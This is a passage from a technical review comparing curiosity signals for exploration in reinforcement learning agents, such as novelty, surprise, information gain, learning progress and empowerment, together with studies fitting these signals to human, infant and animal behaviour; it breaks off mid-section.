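I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G|S)

Aubret and colleagues describe a common procedure:

1. The agent picks one of its skills at random and follows it.
2. A second network, the discriminator, guesses from each state which skill the agent is using.
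3. The agent receives the reward log q(g|s′), where q is the probability the discriminator gave to the correct skill.

(Their survey prints a minus sign in front of this reward, but that would contradict the derivation above it and reward skills for looking alike.)

With four equally likely skills, the reward is −2 bits when the discriminator can only guess and 0 when it is always right. The agent can reach 0 without going far, because four corners of one room are as easy to tell apart as four distant rooms. Aubret and colleagues report that agents trained this way tend to stay near their starting point. A random display doesn't help the discriminator, so this reward gives the agent no reason to seek one out.

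### Curiosity about one question

Most curiosity signals reward an agent for whatever new or informative things it finds, whereas a person often wants one particular answer. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, study this kind of curiosity. Their five properties are:

- Directedness: the learner acts to find one missing piece of information.
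- Cessation when satisfied: the curiosity ends once the learner has the answer.
- Voluntary exposure: the learner seeks out situations that raise questions.
- Transience: the curiosity also ends if something distracts the learner.
- Coherent long-term learning: new questions tend to build on what the learner already knows.

Their main argument for separating specific curiosity from intrinsic reward is that the answer to a question is rarely found where the question arose. A reader who has learned who committed the murder doesn't want to reread that page, but may well return to the bookshop for another mystery. An intrinsic reward for reaching the answer would teach an agent to go back to the page.

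Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with the first three properties. It moves around an 11 × 11 grid with a "bookshop" at the centre. Entering the shop makes the agent curious about one of nine other squares, picked at random. The agent then plans a direct route to that square, with a penalty of 1 for each step on the way, and its curiosity ends when it arrives.

To teach the agent where questions come from, they changed the error that updates its long-term value estimates:

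error = r + γV(s′) − [V(s) + V_curious(s)]

V(s) is the long-term value of a square, and V_curious(s) is its temporary value while the agent is looking for an answer. The temporary value is negative because each remaining step adds a penalty, so subtracting it raises the long-term value. The increase is largest at the shop, the square furthest from the answer, and zero at the answer itself. Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the shop had the highest average value on the grid by the end, although the agent never received an ordinary reward.

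The researchers handled the hardest parts for the agent by telling it when to become curious and where to find the answer, and by giving it a perfect map. They also say they chose the update rule more by intuition than from theory. A complete agent would need to recognise for itself that it lacks information. Ady and colleagues note that Berlyne's conflict is one candidate for that trigger, so the variable missing from Wu's table may be useful here.

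### Rival classifications

Oudeyer and Kaplan's classification also starts from collative variables, but it sorts signals by what the agent compares. For knowledge-based signals, the agent compares observations with expectations; for competence-based signals, results with self-set goals; and for morphological signals, parts of what it senses at one moment. This classification can include signals that Wu's table leaves out, and designers can use it to see what the agent must learn. A knowledge-based signal needs a model of the world or of how often events occur, while synchronicity, a morphological signal, needs no long-term memory.

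Its weakness is that the knowledge category contains signals with opposite effects. One rewards the agent for large prediction errors. Another, "familiarity motivation", gives a reward of C divided by the error, so the agent seeks what it can already predict. The first would draw an agent to the coin room and the second to the steady room.

Aubret and colleagues define surprise, novelty and skill learning in terms of mutual information. Surprise is the mutual information between the next state and the true model of the world, novelty is that between the states the agent visits and its internal representation of them, and skill learning is that between goals and the states or paths they produce.

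These definitions show what each method leaves out. The definition of surprise is the average of

log p(s′ | true model) − log p(s′ | agent's experience)

Because an agent does not know the true model, prediction-error methods drop the term that contains it. This is safe only if the world is deterministic, which explains the noisy TV problem. Learning-progress methods instead replace the true model with the agent's own model after more training. All these methods count as surprise, so a designer cannot tell from the category which of them will cope with noise. Most novelty methods maximise only the variety of states or representations, and the survey found none that explicitly maximises its full definition of novelty.

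The three schemes place the same signals as follows:

| Signal | Wu | Oudeyer and Kaplan | Aubret and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Surprise | Knowledge | Surprise |
| Information gain | Surprise | Knowledge | Surprise |
| Learning progress | Complexity | Knowledge | Surprise |
| Reaching self-set goals | None | Competence | Skill learning |
| Synchronicity | None | Morphological | None |
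| Empowerment | None | Knowledge | Left out |

Sorting by collative variable usefully ties each signal to a psychological trigger that researchers can vary separately. *Breaking down and moving beyond novelty as a trigger of curiosity* gives the example of an unfamiliar flag outside a neighbour's house. On the second day the flag is no longer novel, but you still don't know what it stands for. You should be less curious than on the first day if novelty drives curiosity, but just as curious if uncertainty does. The commentary also argues that people respond to novelty and uncertainty because both suggest that useful learning is likely. In that case, the collative variables would describe the cues for curiosity rather than its purpose.

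The variables also help predict what will distract an agent. Suppose an agent keeps watching one of three lamps. The first alternates between lit and dark, the second behaves like a fair coin, and the third shows one of a million colours at random:

| The agent rewards | Alternating lamp | Coin lamp | Million-colour lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, by counting what it sees | Fades | Fades | Stays near the maximum |
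| Surprise, as surprisal | Fades | Stays at 1 bit | Stays at about 20 bits |
| Change from the last visit | Every visit | Half of visits | Almost every visit |

Oudeyer and Kaplan's scheme would put all three rewards under knowledge, which would hide these differences. But Wu's surprise category also contains information gain, which fades on the coin lamp. Wu acknowledges this by regrouping the signals, separating those that can distinguish noise from something learnable (information gain, falling error and improved compression) from those that can't (prediction error and entropy).

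The million-colour lamp shows that even this grouping depends on what the agent believes. If the agent starts with no idea how common each colour is, every new colour gives it about 0.6 bits of information about the frequencies. An information-seeking agent could therefore keep returning to the lamp for hundreds of thousands of visits before colours repeated often enough for its interest to fade. An agent that already knew the colours were equally likely would gain no information, even on its first visit.

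## Which signals make artificial agents explore well?

The three rooms with lamps give a first comparison. This table shows each room's score for the next visit, with learning progress calculated for a lit lamp:

| Room | Novelty bonus | Expected surprisal | Expected information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady room | 0.10 | 0.08 bits | 0.006 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| Coin room | 0.10 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 0.014 bits |
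| New room | 1 | 1 bit | 0.279 bits | 0.415 bits |

Novelty, information gain and learning progress are all highest in the new room, while surprisal is equal in the new room and the coin room. In larger worlds, an agent can explore badly because its signal rewards the wrong behaviour. An agent that learns by trial and error may also fail to maximise a signal that rewards the right behaviour. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether agents learn from a signal, even when theory shows what it rewards.

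### What a perfect maximiser would do

Viteri and colleagues study agents that maximise their reward perfectly. Their main example is the alarm machine mentioned earlier, whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes:

- Inspection mode shows a digit that tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off.
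- Play mode keeps the display on. The agent chooses the digit by pressing a button, and a coin toss decides its colour.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It already knows how the display works, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by looking for a procedure that turns the history of observations from one into an imitation of the history from the other. The procedure can use randomness, but it must work in every possible world without knowing whether or when the alarm will ring. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if such a procedure can use A's history, given enough time, to imitate any stretch of B's as closely as required. A explores better than B if no such procedure can also imitate A's history from B's.

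A recipe can turn an inspecting agent's history into an imitation of a playing agent's by tossing coins for the colours and copying the alarm signals, but no recipe can do the reverse. Suppose a playing agent has heard nothing for a million steps, and the recipe outputs "it will ring" with probability x. The output is wrong with probability x if the alarm never rings, and with probability 1 − x if it rings later. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more, however long the agent waits.

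Several common rewards nevertheless favour playing:

| Reward | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 100 steps | At most about 20 | About 30 |
| Surprisal, each time the display updates | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, average per step | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Information gain from the first step | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The blank display and the silent alarm give the same observation, so an agent that inspects sees mostly that observation and its count bonus shrinks quickly. An agent that plays can spread its observations over more labels, so an agent maximising the bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. Over an endless run, every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average bonus of zero, so neither total nor average distinguishes good exploration from bad.

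Surprisal rewards playing because each colour yields 1 bit however long the agent watches. Empowerment, the agent's control over what it will observe, also rewards playing, because the buttons determine the digit. The display updates on every other step, so the average is 0.5 bits.

Two other rewards also failed in small examples where one action reveals an unknown bit. An agent rewarded for varied actions and outcomes read the bit only a third of the time, and one rewarded for distinguishable skills read it at most half the time.

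### When information gain succeeds

An agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine if it plans for a fixed number of steps or discounts later gains. If it adds up its gains forever without discounting, inspecting and playing score equally.

They tie because a playing agent can learn almost everything by waiting. In the example, the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. This belief has an entropy of 2 bits. Inspection provides 1 bit immediately, and the alarm later provides the other on average. A playing agent gets both bits from the alarm. After k silent opportunities, its probability that the alarm will still ring is

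1/(2ᵏ + 1)

which is about 0.001 when k is 10.

The calculation also shows that, averaged over the possible worlds, the playing agent ends up knowing almost as much as the inspecting agent. It fails because the test is strict and requires the recipe to work in every world, including one where the alarm rings after a billion steps. A designer who cares about average results might see playing as a delay rather than a failure.

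The incentive to play could do more harm if play mode also hid the alarm. A patient surprisal maximiser would still choose play mode, because the display would keep providing 1 bit every other step, while the alarm could provide only 2 bits in total on average.

Information gain has no such ties if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that, if there are also finitely many actions and observations, every improvement in exploration raises the undiscounted total of information gain. If some policy can learn everything there is to learn about the environment, only policies that do so maximise this total.

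The proof uses the fact that a small average error guarantees a small error in every world. Suppose the least likely world has probability a, and the recipe's average error is ε. Its error in any one world is at most ε/a, because a larger error there would by itself push the average above ε. With 16 equally likely worlds and an average error of 0.001, the worst error is at most 0.016. The argument doesn't apply to the alarm example, because each alarm is less likely than the one before and so there is no smallest probability.

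The theorem also does not apply to the three rooms, because a uniform belief allows infinitely many values for each room's chance of a lit lamp. Rounding each chance to the nearest hundredth would leave 101³, or about a million, possible worlds, and the theorem would then apply. It would still not cover an agent that discounts future information. With γ = 0.9, such an agent prefers 1 bit now to 1,000 bits 100 steps later.

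How an agent measures changes in its beliefs also affects how well it explores. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one by one and never learn the fourth. The information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible combinations of bits, the agent prefers the second option, even though it learns less. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, for a reward of 1.875. Learning a single bit rules out half of the remaining combinations and doubles the probability of the rest, for a reward of 1, so learning three bits one by one earns 3.

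Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that always rises when exploration improves, even with infinitely many worlds, but no general algorithm can calculate it. They tested calculable versions on 22 small sets of worlds. They chose policies for three steps and measured how well the resulting histories could imitate four-step ones. Policies that minimised the average imitation error beat policies chosen for a standard measure of belief change, the Brier score, in 18 sets and lost in two. But the researchers designed parts of this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with criteria set in advance had shown no wins over the Brier score.

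The theorems describe what an agent would do if it could find the best policy for its reward. Real agents must learn that policy, and while learning they may gather useful evidence that the final policy would not collect. A signal whose best policy is flawed can therefore still help in practice.

### Choosing what to learn about

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a simple setting where the agent had several numbers to predict and could observe only one at each step. In the first test, one number was constant, one drifted slowly, and two varied randomly around a fixed average. A good agent would learn the constant and the two averages, then spend most of its time tracking the drifting number.

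Because the problems were simple, Linke and colleagues could test 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings across their experiments, running each 200 times. They also varied how the agent learned. Some agents moved each prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards every new observation. Others lowered that fraction when errors kept changing sign and raised it when errors kept the same sign.

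This adjustment had a large effect on a reward called Weight Change, which measures how far a prediction moves:

reward = step size × size of the error

With a fixed step size, the noisy numbers kept moving the predictions, so they attracted the agent. With an adjustable step size, the agent learned to barely react to noise. An error of 1 might then earn 0.01 on a noisy number and 0.5 on the drifting one. The best settings for each reward gave these average errors:

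| Reward, with adjustable step sizes | Error |
|---|---|
| Weight Change | 0.108 |
| Recent average error divided by its usual spread | 0.109 |
| Change in the variance of the predictions | 0.110 |
| Change in error between two periods | 0.124 |
| Squared error | 0.292 |

The change in error is a form of learning progress that counts both falls and rises as positive. This signal was hard to tune. Only one of twelve choices for the length and overlap of the two periods produced good behaviour with fixed step sizes. None did with adjustable step sizes, and the agent observed all the numbers about equally often.

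In a harder test with eight numbers, Weight Change again gave the lowest error. An approximation of information gain did worse than choosing at random, because one number made large, rare jumps that led the agent to watch almost nothing else. Linke and colleagues attribute this to the approximation's assumption that every number followed a bell curve.

They conclude that researchers should build better learners and give them simple rewards, instead of designing complex rewards to make up for poor learners. The results support this for the problems they tested, but in those problems the agent could observe any number at any time, so it never had to pass through dull states to reach interesting ones. The study also left out visit counts, which would have made the agent observe each number equally often. Because Weight Change rewards movement of the weights, it may favour learning in stages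 over learning more, as in the four-bit example.

### Exploration bonuses in 60 Atari games

Travel matters a lot in Atari games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added different bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained it on 60 games. They first tuned each bonus's settings on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as other researchers usually did.

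On that game, pseudo-counts and random network distillation each averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames. Since random network distillation, the newer method, did no better than pseudo-counts, its higher published scores may come more from the learning algorithm and the amount of training than from its curiosity signal. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module did only slightly better than an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions.

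The bonuses rarely helped elsewhere. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no clear difference between the bonuses and occasional random actions, and random actions were significantly better on *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, gains on some were roughly balanced by losses on others. Scores after 50 million frames show how much the ranking depended on the game:

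| Game | Occasional random actions | Pseudo-counts | Random network distillation | Intrinsic Curiosity Module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 |

Each score averages only a few runs, so a lucky run may explain an outlier such as the 12,156 in *Private Eye*.

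Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned pseudo-counts and random network distillation on five other games, but both still gave little benefit outside a few games, so the choice of tuning game did not explain the poor results. When they extended training to a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only random network distillation kept improving on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

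One possible explanation is that Rainbow already provides some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experiences and trains more often on those it predicted badly, so it can learn from a rare success without an incentive to repeat it. Researchers had also classed the six games as hard because an older algorithm, weaker than Rainbow, failed at them.

The comparison isolates the bonuses, but it may underrate the full methods. In an earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) note that they left out techniques critical to random network distillation's original score. They expect that these techniques could help the other bonuses too.

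### Exploring before the task is known

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*, 2021) tests how well exploration prepares an agent for tasks it hasn't yet received, which a score on one game measures poorly. An agent first explores for 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then receives a task and has 100,000 steps to learn it. Every agent has the same design except for its intrinsic reward.

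The benchmark sorts rewards into three groups:

- Knowledge-based rewards include prediction error, disagreement and random network distillation.
- Data-based rewards encourage the agent to collect varied observations, by maximising entropy.
- Competence-based rewards encourage distinguishable skills.

A later result suggests that varied data helps. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) reports that the CIC method performed best on the benchmark when it rewarded only the distance between a state and its nearest neighbours. CIC still trained its features with a skill-learning objective, so skill learning may have contributed to the result without being part of the reward.

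This setup suits data-based rewards because the agent doesn't know which states its task will require. It is less informative about sparse rewards, where an agent may have to reach one particular place before it can learn anything. The knowledge-based group also includes both disagreement and prediction error, so the group's average may not show how differently the two respond to noise.

### Why the rankings change

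Noise changes the ranking of signals most predictably. In the MountainCar tests by Hou and colleagues, agents using disagreement covered the most ground without noise, while those using learning progress covered the most with it. Resistance to noise offers no advantage when there is none, and a simpler signal may be easier to learn from. *ARM-FM* (2025) compared three signals in small mazes where the agent needs a key to open a door. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module consistently beat random network distillation and disagreement. The mazes contain no noisy television, so the module's main weakness did not matter.

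The features an agent uses can matter as much as its curiosity signal. Aubret and colleagues collected scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* for agents that all used prediction error. The scores were about 160 with raw pixels or inverse-model features, 250 with a random network and 450 with an autoencoder. An agent that learned its features by comparing frames scored 2,276, despite training for the fewest steps.

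The learning algorithm also affects scores. An agent using prediction error with inverse-model features earned about 160 points in that collection, but 1,161 with Rainbow in Ali Taïga and colleagues' tests. Rainbow scored 553 with no bonus, so comparing the two published scores would be a very misleading way to judge the signal.

A fair test therefore changes only the reward. *InDRiVE* (2025) does this for a self-driving agent. It compares disagreement, prediction error and random network distillation using the same world model, features, stored experiences and training budget. However, shared features can suit one reward better than another.

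Tuning is another source of disagreement. Nguyen and Nguyen report that results depend heavily on the weight given to the intrinsic reward, and that the best weight differs between environments and between stages of training. In the Atari study, Ali Taïga and colleagues found that the best weight for pseudo-counts was 0.0005 when tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0.0001 when tuned on five other games, while the best weight for random network distillation was the same in both cases. Developers also have more chances to find a good result when their method has more settings, especially if they tune competing methods less carefully.

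Finally, some tasks don't reward exploration. If almost every action earns feedback, the agent can improve by following the task reward, and a curiosity signal may lead it away from that reward. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) found that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation and an autoencoder-based reward could all slow learning in such an environment.

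A bonus that never fades can also change which policy is best, for example when an agent earns more by exploring than by finishing its task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends rewards that separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty and fall to zero once the agent understands its environment.

Fading is a drawback if the world or the learner changes. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that random network distillation cannot detect when something once too difficult becomes learnable. Its predictor may already match the random target for that input, so the bonus stays low even though the agent now has something to learn. Learning progress, by contrast, can rise again then.

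### Combining novelty and surprise

Signals fail in different ways, so one may make up for another's weakness. Belikov argues for combining complementary rewards and proposes adding limits, such as scarce energy, to keep an agent from repeating one rewarding habit forever. These experiments are planned but have no results yet.

The way the signals are combined matters. For the next visit to each room, adding or multiplying the novelty bonus and the expected surprisal gives:

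| Room | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Steady room | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| Coin room | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| New room | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Both the sum and the product are higher for the new room. In the coin room, the sum will never fall below about 1 because the surprisal doesn't fade, while the product will fall towards zero as visits accumulate. But with multiplication, one signal that wrongly falls to zero cancels the other. Never Give Up avoids this because its lifelong novelty factor never falls below 1.

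Yamani, Williams and MacDonald tested a sum in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*. Their agent measures novelty by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the current image. It measures surprise by the error in a group of models' average prediction of what follows. The agent uses the sum of the two in two ways:

1. It trains more often on stored experiences with a high score. An experience with ten times the score of another is about five times as likely to be picked.
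2. It can also add the score to the task reward, which encourages it to seek out similar experiences.

The tests covered five simulated, image-based control tasks: balancing a pole, spinning an object, catching a ball in a cup, walking and running. Each method had a million training steps and five runs per task. Using the score only to choose stored experiences outperformed the competing methods in four tasks. Also using it as a reward gave the best results overall.

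Yamani and colleagues also tested each signal separately. Choosing experiences by novelty worked better than choosing them by surprise in most tasks, and the two together worked better than either alone. Adding surprise as a reward usually made little difference but reduced performance in the running task. In that task, the best method chose experiences by errors in predicting future reward and used no curiosity signal.

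Some of the benefit therefore comes from learning more from stored experiences rather than from exploring differently. Surprise is also most likely to cause trouble when there is distracting noise, and the tests had none. A plain sum also depends on the scale of each signal. If novelty is usually about 0.5 and surprise about 0.01, surprise will hardly affect the total, however informative it is. Yamani and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance between the signals during training.

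*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* suggests another combination, in which an inverse model chooses the features and a measure of learning replaces the prediction error as the reward. The agent would then ignore some distractions because its features omit them, and lose interest in others because it stops learning from them.

### Strengths, failures and costs

No signal wins in all these tests, so a designer has to start from the environment. The best settings below are where theory or experiments give a signal the most support:

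| Signal | Best setting | Typical failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts and pseudo-counts | Rare task rewards and states that recur or group well | Irrelevant details make every state look new | Very low for a table; higher for a density model |
| Random network distillation | Games with images and rare task rewards | Unfamiliar noise attracts the agent, and the bonus may not return when something becomes learnable | One fixed and one trained network |
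| State entropy | Preparing for an unknown task | The agent may settle in random states | A search through stored states |
| Prediction error | Worlds with little randomness | Noise holds the agent's attention, especially if it can trigger the noise | One world model, usually with an encoder |
| Information gain and disagreement | Noisy worlds, or robots for which each trial is expensive | A wrong prior hides what is unknown, and a small ensemble may never agree about noise | A Bayesian network or several models |
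| Change, divided by visit counts | Mazes that differ in every episode | A display that never repeats stays rewarding | An encoder and a record of each episode |
| Learning progress | Worlds that mix easy, hard and unlearnable material | The agent gives up before progress begins, or earns rewards for relearning | An older model or a network that predicts errors |
| Weight Change | Tracking several moving targets | Noise attracts agents with fixed step sizes | Almost none beyond the learner |
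| Empowerment | Keeping many options open | The agent stays where it has control and may learn nothing new | Estimating how actions affect later observations |

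## Which signals describe human and animal exploration?

Psychologists and neuroscientists use curiosity signals to describe how people and animals explore. They build an artificial agent for each signal, give it the same choices a person or animal faced, and see which agent's choices best match the ones the person or animal made. The best-matching agent need not be good at exploring, because people and animals may explore badly too.

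### Fitting an agent to behaviour

A model of behaviour has to give a probability to every action a person could take. Most use the softmax rule, which converts the value Q of each action into a probability:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

The sum is over all available actions b, and β sets how closely choices follow the values. The choice is random when β is zero, and as β gets high the person almost always takes the action with the highest value.

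Suppose someone must enter one of the three rooms with lamps and values each room only by its score for the next visit. With β = 2, the probabilities are:

| Room | Novelty seeker | Surprise seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Steady room | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Coin room | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| New room | 0.75 | 0.46 |

A visit to the new room favours the novelty model, and a visit to the coin room favours the surprise model. A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to all the choices a person made. Researchers adjust β and the model's other settings to maximise this likelihood.

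A model with many parameters can fit noise in the data, so researchers often fit it to some participants and test it on the others. They can also simulate participants from each model to check that the procedure identifies the model that produced the data. Finally, they can simulate the best-fitting model to see whether it behaves like people, since all the models compared may be poor.

### People who kept exploring a random region

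In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people for a task with 58 ordinary images and three goal images. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three disks, and had to reach a goal five times.

A path of six images led to the goal. At each image on the path, one disk led onward and another led to one of two trap images, from which people had to return to the start. At the fourth image, the third disk led to a region of 50 images, none of which was the goal. Two disks there led to another of the 50 at random, like a button for changing channels on a noisy TV, and the third always led back to the path.

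Participants knew that the three goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Everyone found the same goal, because the chance of reaching another was about one in 100 million. Modirshanechi and colleagues varied what this goal paid, so people who found 2 francs could hope for more, unlike those who found 4. The researchers call this expectation reward optimism.

The analysis covered 57 participants, leaving out two who did not finish and four who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. The more optimistic people were, the longer they searched after finding the goal and the more time they spent in the random region. The 2-franc group's searches did not appear to get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, although they had nothing to gain.

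Most participants had not simply lost their way. When asked to draw a map afterwards, at least 75% correctly drew any given link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path.

The researchers then compared four agents. Three sought novelty, surprisal and information gain, one each, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward but started with high expectations of finding money. All four combined planning with habits and could forget. The novelty-seeking agent described the largest share of participants, both overall and within each of the three groups, and the information-gain agent came second overall. The novelty-seeking agent predicted just over 40% of actions in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

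The novelty reward was minus the logarithm of how often an image had appeared relative to all the others. For a person who knows 40 images and has made 200 observations, ignoring forgetting, an image seen once gives a reward of about 4.8 and an image seen 20 times gives about 2.4. The random region has 50 images, so most of them stay rare for a long time.

In their *Supplementary materials to “Novelty as a drive of human exploration”*, Modirshanechi and colleagues also simulated agents that cared only about their intrinsic reward:

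| Agent seeks | Median actions to first goal | Searches in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Get shorter |
| Novelty | 68 | Get longer |
| Surprise | 74 | Get longer, and over half never leave the region in round five |
| Nothing (random clicks) | 236 | Stay the same |

People in the 2-franc group did not exactly match any of the three curious agents, because their searches stayed about the same length. The novelty model reproduced this pattern only when money-seeking was added to it.

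The evidence for reward optimism comes mainly from the differences between the groups. The models do not test it independently, because the researchers let the weights on novelty and money differ by group. The researchers also describe their models, which have up to 27 fitted parameters, as summaries of the data, not proof of how people think. Some of the searching was also reasonable, since participants knew that better goals existed and the region was the largest unexplored area.

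### Novelty for exploring, surprise for learning

*Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, tested 12 people on a simpler task with ten images, a goal and no randomness. Participants needed 118 actions on average to find the goal for the first time, compared with about 10,000 for random clicking. The traps soon became familiar, so the images nearest the goal were the most novel, and seeking novelty led people toward the goal.

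After five rounds, the researchers swapped two images without warning. Participants took 68 actions on average to find the goal again. The best model of how quickly they adapted needed surprise as well as novelty, but it used surprise to set the learning rate, not as a reward. An expected event changed the values of actions at a rate of 0.06, and a highly surprising one at more than eight times that.

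Using surprise as a reward instead gave worse predictions. Before people first found the goal, the best such model predicted 46% of their actions, compared with 51% for the model with both novelty and surprise-driven learning. EEG recordings from ten participants also showed different patterns for novelty and surprise. An agent could likewise use surprise to drive learning rather than as a reward, so that it learns faster after the world changes without being drawn to noise.

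### Medium complexity and learning progress

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, studied what holds the attention of seven- and eight-month-old babies. The babies watched a box on a screen rise and fall repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. The chance of seeing the toy varied between sequences, and each sequence ended when the baby looked away for more than a second. A statistical model that learned from the same events calculated the surprisal of each event.

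Babies were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising, as a Wundt curve would suggest. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, the surprisal of an event with a probability of 42%. The effect was small. An event whose surprisal was one standard deviation from the average raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, with three boxes, the increase was 43% in a model that tracked which event followed which.

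Kidd and colleagues use "complexity" to mean surprisal. A preference for medium surprisal does not guarantee learning. If a toy appeared at random half the time, its surprisal would stay at about 1 bit, like that of the coin room's lamp, which is close to the level the babies preferred. One explanation for the preference, given in *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, is that moderately complex material tends to be the most learnable. If so, medium complexity would be a rough cue for learning progress.

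Several studies have tested more directly whether learning progress guides exploration. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among learning activities. They found evidence that people used both their success rate and their rate of improvement to choose. Either signal takes little computation, and together they could keep a learner from practising easy tasks endlessly or attempting hopeless ones.

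Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, separated people's decision to leave a sequence of events from their choice of which sequence to explore next. People stayed longer with a sequence while they were making progress on it. When they left, they preferred sequences that they expected to make more progress on and that looked more novel.

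The same pattern appears in children. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where cartoon characters were hiding on a touchscreen. The children could switch characters at any time, and they chose ones that were more novel and offered more learning progress. Those who gave more weight to learning progress also learned better.

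These results do not settle which formula people use. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for a formula that also rewards rising errors, and call for new experiments to distinguish between the formulas. Changing the rules of a task would be a good test, because it makes errors rise at first.

### Curiosity as people report it

Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, in *Quantifying Curiosity*, measured curiosity by asking people to rate it, rather than by tracking their movements. In two online experiments, with 101 and 99 adults, participants saw 50 digs in two gold mines. Each dig produced gold or rocks. On 30% of digs, a bandit stole any gold and left rocks. After every dig, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had done this.

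This design can separate surprise from how much there is to learn. Suppose a mine contains gold on 70% of digs and the bandit stays away 70% of the time. The chance of seeing gold is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so gold and rocks are about equally surprising. A participant who sees gold knows that the bandit stayed away and would learn nothing more from being told. After rocks, there is a 59% chance that he came, so finding out whether he did would provide 0.98 bits of information.

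Expected information gain accounted for most of the explained variation in ratings. Two measures of it, one about the bandit and one about the mine, explained 32.5% of the variation in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Adding surprise and general uncertainty about the mine raised these figures only to 33% and 31%, though surprise still had a small effect of its own.

The question itself may explain part of this result. After seeing gold, participants already knew the answer, so low curiosity on those digs would almost automatically favour information gain over surprise. They also could not act on their curiosity, for example by looking for footprints.

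### Do different tasks explain the disagreement?

Participants in the task with the random region were looking for money, whereas Kidd's babies had no assigned goal. The review *Curiosity-driven exploration* describes a growing consensus that curious behaviour is not directed at a goal. On that view, the search for francs would not be pure curiosity. Modirshanechi and colleagues leave open whether such a search and pure curiosity share the same mechanisms.

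Which signal describes exploration may also depend on how far away the options are. Someone choosing an activity from a menu can compare their progress on each one. But a person lost among 58 images has made no measurable progress on places they haven't found yet, though they can still tell which images look unfamiliar.

The studies also compared different signals. Modirshanechi and colleagues treated learning progress as related to information gain and did not fit it separately. The patterns in both of Poli and colleagues' tasks were noisy but learnable, so a preference for learning progress in these tasks does not show that people would leave a purely random region.

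Novelty and learning progress both guided choices in Poli and colleagues' tasks, so one does not rule out the other. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* also warns that an average over participants can hide differences in why people explore. Task differences therefore look like a good but untested explanation. A direct test would fit all these signals to the same people, once with a paid goal and once without.

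### Twenty objectives in a simulated fly

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 intrinsic objectives with the behaviour and brain activity of nine fruit flies. Other researchers recorded the flies' brains while they walked on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

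Kutscher and colleagues put each agent in a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. Each agent trained for 50 million decisions with only its intrinsic reward. The researchers then stopped its learning, put it, without sight or smell, on a virtual ball, and recorded nine 30-minute runs.

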